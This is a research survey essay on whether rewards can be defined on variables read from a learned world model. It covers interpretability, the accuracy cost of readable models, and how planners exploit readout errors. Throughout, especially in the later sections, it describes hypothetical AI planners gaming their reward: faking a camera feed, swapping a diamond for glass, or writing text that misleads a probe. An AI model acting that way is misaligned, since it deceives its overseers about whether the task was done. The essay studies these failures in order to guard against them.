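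Some researchers doubt the broader conclusion. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that a major reason for studying networks was to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. If a description of a network has been tested mostly on ordinary text, we don't yet know whether it can help anticipate such problems.

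These particular networks may also use human concepts because their training data contained them. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and chose the categories that the early image network learned to recognise. A model that learns only from camera footage or motor movements gets neither human-written text nor human-chosen categories.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

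AlphaZero is a better test in this respect because it learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero and finds some that appear to go beyond what human players knew. A strong predictor or planner can therefore contain concepts that experts lack, even in a game people have studied for centuries.

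Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to four top grandmasters, who studied chess positions that illustrated them. All four improved at solving such positions. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players learned from puzzles instead of verbal explanations. Their comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but it was hard to tell how complete that understanding was.

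This weakens the assumption that people can't come to understand a model's unfamiliar concepts. They may be able to, at least when they are experts and can practise with quick feedback. But this evidence comes from only four players, and solving puzzles well is a lower standard than defining a reward. In chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a player who learns a new concept slightly wrong loses some games and can correct the mistake. If people define a reward on a slightly wrong concept, the score itself is wrong, and a planner that exploits the mistake will appear to succeed.

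### Choosing among similar variables

A commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* objects that a model may divide the same world in many ways, so several of its variables may roughly match one human concept, and which ones it contains depends on how it was trained. This objection is the one most directly relevant to defining rewards. The essay itself notes that we can group people by ethnicity, profession or political movement, and that each grouping is useful but can't be derived from the others. The author replied that if concepts really lie on a continuum, the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. That may be too strong, because the world could favour a small cluster of similar variables without favouring any one of them.

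Any variable in the cluster works for most purposes, but defining a reward requires one that stays correct in unusual states, and ordinary data is a poor way to find it. Suppose a model has 1,000 variables that resemble "the diamond is in the vault", and each is wrong in one ordinary scene out of 10,000. If we check them against 10,000 random ordinary scenes, each has about a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes, so about 370 of them will pass.

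People can do better by staging unusual scenes. They could hang a photograph over the lens, swap the diamond for glass or replay yesterday's footage, and see which variables change with the diamond. If each kind of trick exposed half of the remaining wrong variables, nine kinds would leave fewer than one of the 370 on average. But this assumes that the variables fail independently, and wrong variables that depend on a weakness nobody has thought of would all pass every test.

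The commenter concludes that finding a good goal can't be separated from how the AI learns its model. The orbit experiments support this. Liu and colleagues obtained an accurate force variable by training a network that could use only two past positions, not by searching harder in the network that used 100. The two-position network predicted less accurately.

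## How much predictive accuracy does understandability cost?

In the orbit experiments, the network with the more useful variables predicted slightly less accurately. Christiano and colleagues give a general reason to expect such a loss of accuracy. People learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments, while a network learns by gradient descent, which makes a huge number of tiny adjustments to its weights to reduce prediction error. The steps of the two processes don't correspond, so there is no reason to expect both to need the same effort to learn the same thing. Gradient descent may need far less effort for some kinds of knowledge.

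They illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version of AlphaFold might cost much less than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which the best way to learn about biology is to train large networks on biological data. People might then know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

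The SmartVault's predictor might learn an obscure fact about transistors that lets an innocent-looking sequence of actions corrupt a computer's memory. Suppose people have honest AI assistants to help them learn what the predictor knows, but can use only slightly more computation than it took to train the predictor. If they learn less efficiently than the predictor did, they will run out of computation before they discover the fact, and their best model will predict that the diamond is safe when it isn't.

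The argument shows that understandability could greatly reduce predictive accuracy, not that it typically does. Christiano and colleagues say that either process could be more efficient, depending on the knowledge. Newton found the law of gravity from far less data than the network Vafa and colleagues studied, which failed to learn it from ten million simulated solar systems. People may also need much less effort to understand a finished model than to discover what it contains, as in the example of the aliens' simulation.

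### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. She urges courts, hospitals and others to use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than a hundred pieces of information, but three rules about age, sex and prior offences predict new arrests about as well, and a defendant's lawyer can check them quickly.

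*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if we consider the whole process of turning data into knowledge. Interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who can read a model may notice that it relies on a mistyped age or a badly defined column, correct the data and train again. But the paper also finds that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, meaning that it uses few terms, and especially when it has to be extremely small.

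The claim is most convincing for tables in which every column means something, such as age, blood pressure or number of prior arrests. If the outcome is also noisy, many models come close to the best achievable accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. The claim is less convincing for camera frames, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin does give an example from computer vision, a classifier that identifies a bird by matching parts of the picture to parts of birds in its training images. People can see which parts it matched, but the classifier uses an ordinary deep network to compute how similar they are.

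A world model that learns from sensors has to turn footage into quantities such as the positions of the guard, the door and the diamond, and then predict how these will change. Rudin's argument gives some reason to hope that readable rules could do the predicting. It gives much less reason to hope that they could identify the diamond from pixels, the step where the model can misclassify a convincing fake as the real diamond.

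### Measuring the cost in computation

A difference in accuracy is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to convert it into computation. Let $L_o(C)$ be the loss of the best opaque model that someone can train with computation $C$, and $L_u(C)$ the loss of the best understandable one. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. The overhead is the number $k$ for which

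$$L_u(kC) = L_o(C).$$

Suppose both losses fall in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, so that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the understandable model's loss is always 5 percent higher. Then $1.05\,(kC)^{-0.05} = C^{-0.05}$, which gives

$$k = 1.05^{1/0.05} = 1.05^{20} \approx 2.7.$$

The understandable model needs nearly three times the computation to close a gap that looks trivial. It needs 1.2 times the computation to close a gap of 1 percent, 6.7 times for 10 percent, and 87 times for 25 percent.

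The overhead can be larger still, because some of the loss is irreducible: it comes from events, such as coin tosses, that no amount of computation can predict. If half of the opaque model's loss is irreducible, a 5 percent gap in total loss is a 10 percent gap in the part that training can reduce. If only that part follows the power law, the overhead is 6.7 instead of 2.7.

In these examples $k$ is the same at every scale. A constant overhead already fails Christiano's strictest test, which requires the extra share of computation to shrink towards zero. If the understandable model's loss falls more slowly with computation, the overhead grows with scale. Suppose both models have a loss of 1 at $C = 1$, but the understandable model's loss falls as $C^{-0.048}$ instead of $C^{-0.05}$. The overhead is then $C^{0.05/0.048 - 1}$, or about $C^{0.042}$, which is 1.8 at a million units of computation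 and 3.2 at a trillion. Comparing two small models can't distinguish this case from a constant overhead, so researchers have to measure the gap at several scales.

The formula also treats every prediction as equally important. Suppose an opaque model has a loss of 0.8, and an understandable model matches it on 99 percent of scenes but does worse by one nat on the other 1 percent. The understandable model's average loss is only 0.01 higher, which corresponds to an overhead of about 1.3. But if that 1 percent is the scenes with elaborate tampering, a planner will search for exactly those scenes. Where data is scarce, an understandable model may do better than an opaque one, as PoE-World's small programs did with under a minute of Atari play. Its overhead is then below 1.

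### Language models built to be readable

The largest measured loss of predictive accuracy comes from a design that makes nearly every step of the computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

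To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy, freezing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining part is the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later component copies that kind to the end of the string.

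Gao and colleagues understood some circuits well enough to predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and long lists did cause mistakes, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. Someone defining a reward would want this kind of knowledge about the variable for "diamond in the vault", because it shows where the variable will be wrong before a planner finds those errors.

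But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable capability. With the exponent from the worked example, this means a loss 26 to 41 percent higher for the same computation. Some of the extra computation is due to poor engineering, since many neurons stop responding during training and ordinary software spends time multiplying by zeros. Gao and colleagues expect to improve on both problems, but think sparse networks will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

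They also found that the trade-off can improve with size. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. However, they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each circuit they explained in detail took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that some of that work could be automated, because it finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

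A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then computes its prediction from them. Using only those concepts reduces accuracy, so the hybrid designs surveyed in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) add an unlabelled channel for everything the named concepts miss.

Guide Labs used a hybrid of this kind for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the team extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. Just before its output, Steerling represents the text as a sum of contributions from the named concepts and a remainder. People can therefore calculate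 exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the probability of a word, and they can strengthen or weaken a concept.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation, using two types of language model. They report that the layer reduces predictive accuracy by the same small amount at every scale. It takes up 4 percent of the parameters at Steerling's size and would take up less than 1 percent in the largest models. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the average for open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

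This is the best evidence so far that a model can be readable in a useful way without much overhead, but these figures don't give a precise value for $k$. The rival models differ from Steerling in their data and training methods as well as in readability. The internal comparison is cleaner, but Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a fixed shift in the scaling exponents. $k$ could stay constant if those exponents describe how to divide computation between a larger network and more data, but if they describe how fast the loss falls, even a fixed shift would make $k$ grow, as in the example above. Predictions based on the small models also missed Steerling's final loss by up to 0.11 nats. For a loss of 2.2 nats that is 5 percent, enough to change the overhead by a factor of 2.7.

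A small loss of accuracy may also mean that the model is less understandable than its labels suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component can predict a concept and still encode other information. For example, a "diamond" unit might output 0.93 when the diamond is real and 0.91 when the camera shows a good photograph of one. Later parts of the network could use the difference to predict the footage, while people would read both values as "diamond present". This leaked information would help the model stay accurate. The paper adds a penalty that discourages each component from encoding anything beyond its own concept. Researchers who report how much accuracy a concept model loses should ideally measure leakage too, because otherwise a model with incomplete labels can seem understandable with little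 loss of accuracy.

Both designs also model text. Steerling's concepts describe what a passage is about, and a passage that says a diamond is safe can be false. Christiano asked for a competitive model whose variables are good enough to define a correct reward on, and nobody has yet measured the overhead of meeting that requirement.

### The weather forecast

In weather forecasting, models that people wrote compete directly with models that learned from data. A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how temperature, pressure, wind and humidity will change in each cell. Most of the rules are equations from physics, and the rest are approximations for things smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds. Every variable has a name and scientists can give a reason for every rule, although nobody follows all the arithmetic.

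GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), replaces the equations with a neural network. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. In their tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. It produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip, whereas the physics-based model runs on a supercomputer.

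Later learned weather models also outperformed physics-based ones. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) produces many possible forecasts instead of one, and beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 targets. In February 2025, ECMWF began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the learned model was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

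More computation would help the physics-based models, but halving the horizontal spacing of the grid takes about eight times as much, because there are four times as many columns of air and each time step has to be half as long. Even then, the approximations for small-scale processes would cause errors. There may be no realistic $k$ at which the readable model catches up in average accuracy.

Yet people can easily set goals on an opaque weather model using only its outputs. GraphCast predicts 227 named quantities at each of about a million points on the globe, including the temperature two metres above the ground and the wind at ten metres. An electricity grid manager could write a reward that penalises shortages, compute the expected wind power from the predicted wind, and search for the cheapest schedule of backup plants.

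This works because the outputs have reliable meanings. GraphCast was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by correcting a physics-based model with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. If one thermometer is faulty, its readings differ from those of its neighbours and from the physics-based model's predictions, so the reconstruction can give them less weight. GraphCast, which is opaque, therefore got its named quantities from an understandable model. The owner of a SmartVault has no such record of where the diamond was when somebody fooled every camera.

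The manager's plans also don't affect the weather or the instruments. But if a company earned a bonus whenever the official temperature in a town stayed above freezing, a planner could put a heater next to the weather station. If the model's "temperature" comes from that station, the output would accurately predict the station's reading even though the rest of the town was colder. Rewards on named outputs are also useless when the goal depends on something that isn't among those outputs, such as whether a farmer's crop survives.

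Even with accurate measurements, a named variable in a learned weather model may be reliable only for familiar weather. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing all the strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The model then predicted weaker storms when the strongest ones occurred. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. A forecaster who cares about average accuracy should prefer the learned model, but someone planning for an unprecedented storm has reason to consult both. So does a planner that looks for untried plans, since those plans may lead to situations unlike the training data.

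NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that Kochkov and colleagues at Google presented in 2024, uses physical equations for large-scale motion and a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Its forecasts are competitive with those of the best learned models up to about ten days ahead. So people may be able to keep part of a model readable where they know good equations, and lose little accuracy. They know far fewer such equations for human behavior, such as theft.

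### The target is moving

An understandable model has to match the best opaque model of its own time, and language models have recently improved very quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from a simpler and "less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Christiano and colleagues feared something close to this in 2021.

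The published measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss defined above. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and take the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate". If that probability were 0.4, the result would be 0.92. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over every token.

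OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

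A delay in building a readable model matters more when opaque models are improving quickly. Suppose the best opaque model has a loss of 0.80, and researchers need a year to build a readable model as good as the one that was best when they started. At the older pace, their model would have a loss of about 0.822, equivalent to an overhead of 1.7 using the exponent from the worked example. At the newer pace, its loss would be 0.956 and the equivalent overhead would be 35. A design that can adopt each improvement immediately is in a much better position. If its only disadvantage is a 5 percent higher loss, it would be about 22 months behind at the older pace and only three months behind at the newer one. Designs that add something to ordinary training, as Steerling does, are therefore more likely to keep up than designs that need their own training methods.

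It is unclear whether the newer pace will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and the pace should slow. The measurements may also mislead. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the set of test code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If two models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 8 nats, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predict equally well. Comparisons between a readable model and an opaque one should therefore use the total for the same text.

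Matching an opaque model's loss might still not be enough to compete with it, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much this matters, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall. A readable predictor would therefore need to benefit from reinforcement learning too, which might change what its variables stand for.

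Developers could also agree to slow the progress of the models that readable models have to match. Pachocki proposed common limits on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the idea, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Researchers working on readable models would then have a fixed loss to aim for and more time to reach it. Ivanov's estimate suggests that a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

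## What happens when a system optimises a reward read from the model?

A readout is any function that turns a world model's internal state into a named quantity, such as the probability that the diamond is in the vault. Suppose people use a readout from a competitive world model as the reward. A planner or training process then searches for whatever raises that quantity, so the readout's errors on the highest-scoring plans matter more than its average accuracy. The same is true when the reward comes from a human judging camera footage.

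For example, suppose 1 percent of candidate plans tamper with the sensors, and the readout misses the tampering in 0.1 percent of those. The readout is then wrong about one plan in 100,000, which would look excellent in any ordinary test.

| Plans searched | Expected number of undetected tampering plans | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

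An undetected plan does harm only if it scores best, but it often will, as the faked feed did in the SmartVault example.

The last column assumes that the plans are independent. If the million plans consisted of 100 basic ideas with 10,000 variants each, and the readout were right or wrong about all the variants of an idea together, the expected number would still be 10, but the chance of finding any would be only 0.1 percent.

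Real planners do not draw plans independently. They search near plans that have already scored well, which is more dangerous. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner that draws 300 plans, keeps the best 30, draws another 300 near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. If an early draw contains a high-scoring fake, later draws will contain many more. For this reason, the survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

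### Three faults

A bad plan can get a high reward because of a prediction error, a misreading or drift.

In a prediction error, the model is wrong about what will happen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a certain region. The training data never showed the car there. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place within a few frames, so even a perfect readout would rate the plan as safe.

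A misreading is an error in the readout when the model itself is right. For example, the human simulator is a readout that reports a diamond when the camera shows a perfect photograph of one.

Drift happens when further training changes the model after people have defined the readout. The readout still uses the same internal numbers, but they no longer stand for the same thing. In an ontological crisis, the model may no longer represent what they originally stood for at all.

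Prediction errors, misreadings and drift need different tests. People can detect prediction errors by comparing predictions with later sensor data. This comparison doesn't reveal misreadings, because a model that correctly predicts a faked picture still matches the sensor data. To find misreadings, people have to test cases where they know the truth by other means, and they have to repeat those tests after every update to find drift.

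### Reward heads in latent world models

Many planning systems already read rewards from a learned state. Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, compresses camera images into a latent state, predicts how that state will change, and uses a small network called a reward head to predict the reward from it. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied this kind of model on four simulated control tasks. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, even if the real system would have gone elsewhere. When the familiar states had high rewards, the model predicted too much reward.

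*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) presents MPAIL2, a system that trains a reward head on real robots from demonstrations of a task, without being given any rewards. The reward head learns to score changes seen in the demonstrations higher than changes seen in the robot's own experience. A planner searches the world model for actions with high scores, the robot carries them out, and the results are added to the examples that should score lower. Behaviour that scores high without resembling the demonstrations therefore loses its advantage at the next update.

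In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up and place an object with 82 percent success. Without the planner, which searches the learned reward, it reached only 16 percent. But between the best saved version and the last one, success fell from 100 to 62 percent at pushing a block, from 82 to 68 percent at pick-and-place, and from 55 to 35 percent at putting a mug on a plate. Han and colleagues chose the best version after the fact, which exaggerates the decline, but they also describe instability as a known problem with rewards that keep changing in opposition to the robot's behaviour.

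This reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations. People can use it without understanding the latent state, but they can't tell from the score whether a resemblance is genuine. The planners that Yin and colleagues studied also rely on resemblance. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted state is close to the encoded picture. For a SmartVault, a picture of a diamond on a pedestal would be a poor goal.

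### Scoring a state that people can read

A readout can also start from variables with plain names. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, present StateFactory, which uses a language model to turn text observations into a list of objects and their attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It turns the goal into a similar list, and a second model measures how close the words are in meaning. The reward is

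$$\hat r = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{k\in g}\max_i\big[\text{sim}(d_k, d_i)\,\psi(k,i)\big],$$

where $k$ runs over the $|g|$ objects in the goal and $i$ over the objects in the current state. $\text{sim}$ compares the objects' names $d$, and $\psi$ is the average similarity of their attributes.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 2,454 recorded attempts at household tasks, science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and block stacking. They measured error on a scale where 0 means the predicted and true rewards rise and fall together, about 0.71 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they are opposites. StateFactory's error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best language model that judged progress directly. Reward models trained on one kind of task did well on it, but their error rose by an average of 138 percent on the others. A model trained on all five kinds had an error of 0.282,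 slightly better than StateFactory, which had no training on any of them.

Splitting the state into parts accounted for much of the reduction in error. The error was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.43 with a written summary, 0.35 with a list of objects, and 0.30 with separate attributes. In a summary such as "blue mug on the table", the colour makes it harder to notice that the location has changed.

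When an agent used the rewards to rank a few proposed actions, its success rate also rose, from 34 to 56 percent on the household tasks and from 23 to 35 percent on the science experiments. This is a very light search, though, and Shen and colleagues tried a deeper tree search only as a case study.

An invented example shows how a stronger search might exploit this readout. The goal is a diamond located in the vault. In one possible future, the real diamond is in a van and a glass diamond is in the vault. Suppose "glass diamond" has a similarity of 0.8 to "diamond", and "van" has a similarity of 0.3 to "vault". The real diamond scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 and the glass one scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The formula takes the higher score, so a plan that swaps the diamonds gets 0.8. A plan without the swap keeps the real diamond in the vault with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses it to the van, so it gets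 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. The planner therefore chooses the swap, even though every variable in this state is readable and correct.

### Safety filters for robots

Robotics researchers have tested readouts on real hardware as latent safety filters. A filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if it seems likely to lead to a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) defines failure inside a world model so that the filter can handle failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling.

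A classifier $\ell(z)$ first learns from labelled examples to give a negative number when the latent state $z$ is a failure. The system then uses imagined futures to learn a value for each state, roughly

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. $V$ is the closest the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on. If the best available future has values of $\ell$ of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, then $V$ is 0.1, however well that future ends. When the state predicted after the proposed action has a $V$ below a threshold such as 0.15, the filter switches to a fallback policy that maximises $V$.

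People can also define a failure with an image. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply one while the robot is running, and the filter avoids latent states that are too similar to it.

A filter can only avoid hazards that the latent state represents. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 85 percent of trials.

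An accuracy test would have given little warning. A simple classifier detected overheating with 87 percent accuracy from the ordinary camera's images and 97 percent from infrared images. But most moments were safe, so a classifier could be right most of the time while detecting little overheating. The researchers estimated that the ordinary images removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about overheating, while the infrared images removed 80 percent.

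In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed a spill once it had started, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so once.

A world model can also discard something the camera clearly shows. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) used a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. The images showed the block, but training the model to predict its own next latent state did little to preserve information about it. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave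 the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

They had calibrated this filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8 percent. But it accepted 15.3 percent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate was still low because most of the dangers were walls, which a filter can guard against using the ball's position. A planner searching for a route that the filter allows would find the dangerous actions around the block that the filter wrongly accepts.

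Adding safety labels to the world model's training reduced the figure only to 11.6 percent, while a separate network trained on the safety labels alone reduced it to 2.9 percent. The separate network also refused 16 percent of safe actions instead of 30 percent, and the planner reached 72 percent of its goals instead of 39 percent. This network is practical for checking one action at a time, but for a long plan it would need future camera images or its own prediction of how its state will change. People would then have to build and check a second world model.

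### Rewards from a language model's features

Robot safety filters usually use the readout to veto actions. Training a language model on readouts puts more direct pressure on the readouts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) took this approach to reduce false factual claims by Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The readouts were probes, small networks that estimate from the model's activations whether a claim is false or whether a correction is good. The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

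When a probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response. Other probes score that response, and the score is part of the reward for reinforcement learning. The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent, but most of the reduction came from using the probes while the model was writing. Putting corrections into the text made the model's later claims more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. When run without the probes, the trained model made 10 percent fewer false claims. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini.

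Training against a readout can make it less reliable. The system may learn the behaviour people want, or it may learn to produce whatever the readout scores well, and both earn the same reward. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read text from the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, but it could still write text that misleads the frozen copy.

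They checked for this and found no sign of it. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 and 63.6), so it hadn't improved its record by saying less. As a direct test for drift, they also moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model in one training run. After 360 training steps, the probes selected good corrections about equally well on both models. In another test, they used the probes to choose the best of up to 256 responses by the untrained model, and the share of good corrections kept rising with the number of responses.

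These results show that a readout can survive moderate optimisation. But a search over 256 responses is much smaller than a search over a million plans, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change the result. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades. The team checked some of these by hand, but if Gemini consistently classifies a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes may reward such claims and the evaluation may count them as successes.

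### Pessimism under uncertainty

A planner can lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Seo and colleagues train several small networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid.

In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, the arm failed in 41 percent of attempts with no filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with the pessimistic one. But the pessimistic filter overrode 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter, and the arm left 8 percent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 percent.

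Disagreement is an unreliable warning, because networks that learned from the same data can agree on the same mistake. Berger and colleagues found that when an imagined future drifts back to familiar states, disagreement falls while the real error grows. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore measure how far recent predictions were from what the sensors then showed. Their filter uses these errors to set a radius $q$ around the predicted state $\hat z$, and judges an action by the worst state within it:

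$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q} V(z).$$

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement signal hardly changed, and the older filters let the car crash. The prediction error rose at once, and the new filter steered the car away. The extra search raised the time per step from 18 to about 40 milliseconds, and in another simulation a robot arm using the new filter left more tasks unfinished. The method also reacts only after the model has made some errors, so it can't prevent a disaster caused by the first one.

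Neither kind of pessimism addresses misreadings. If the model confidently and correctly predicts that a photograph will fool the camera, the networks agree and the prediction matches the sensors, so nothing lowers the reward.

People can also make the readout itself more cautious, but the less it can distinguish good plans from bad ones, the more good plans it then blocks. Kim and colleagues set their filter to stop the arm at a lower probability of a spill, aiming to let through about 12 percent of the movements that cause spills. With a full bottle, the arm then poured in 14 percent of trials, with or without the touch sensor. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter allowed it in 60 percent of trials with touch but 18 percent with only the camera.

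### Limiting the search

Another remedy is to optimise the score less hard. In the example with a million plans and ten undetected fakes, a planner that takes the top-scoring plan will probably choose a fake. If it instead picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, its chance of choosing a fake is at most 0.1 percent. But if one genuine plan is far better than the rest, the planner will almost certainly miss it, while a rival that takes the top-scoring plan may find it.

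Yin and colleagues found that a better search mostly helped the systems they tested on simulated robot tasks. Across 1,188 attempts, they changed only how the planner drew its candidate plans, keeping the world models and the number of plans the same. Failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55 percent of the original failures were due to the search and not the model.

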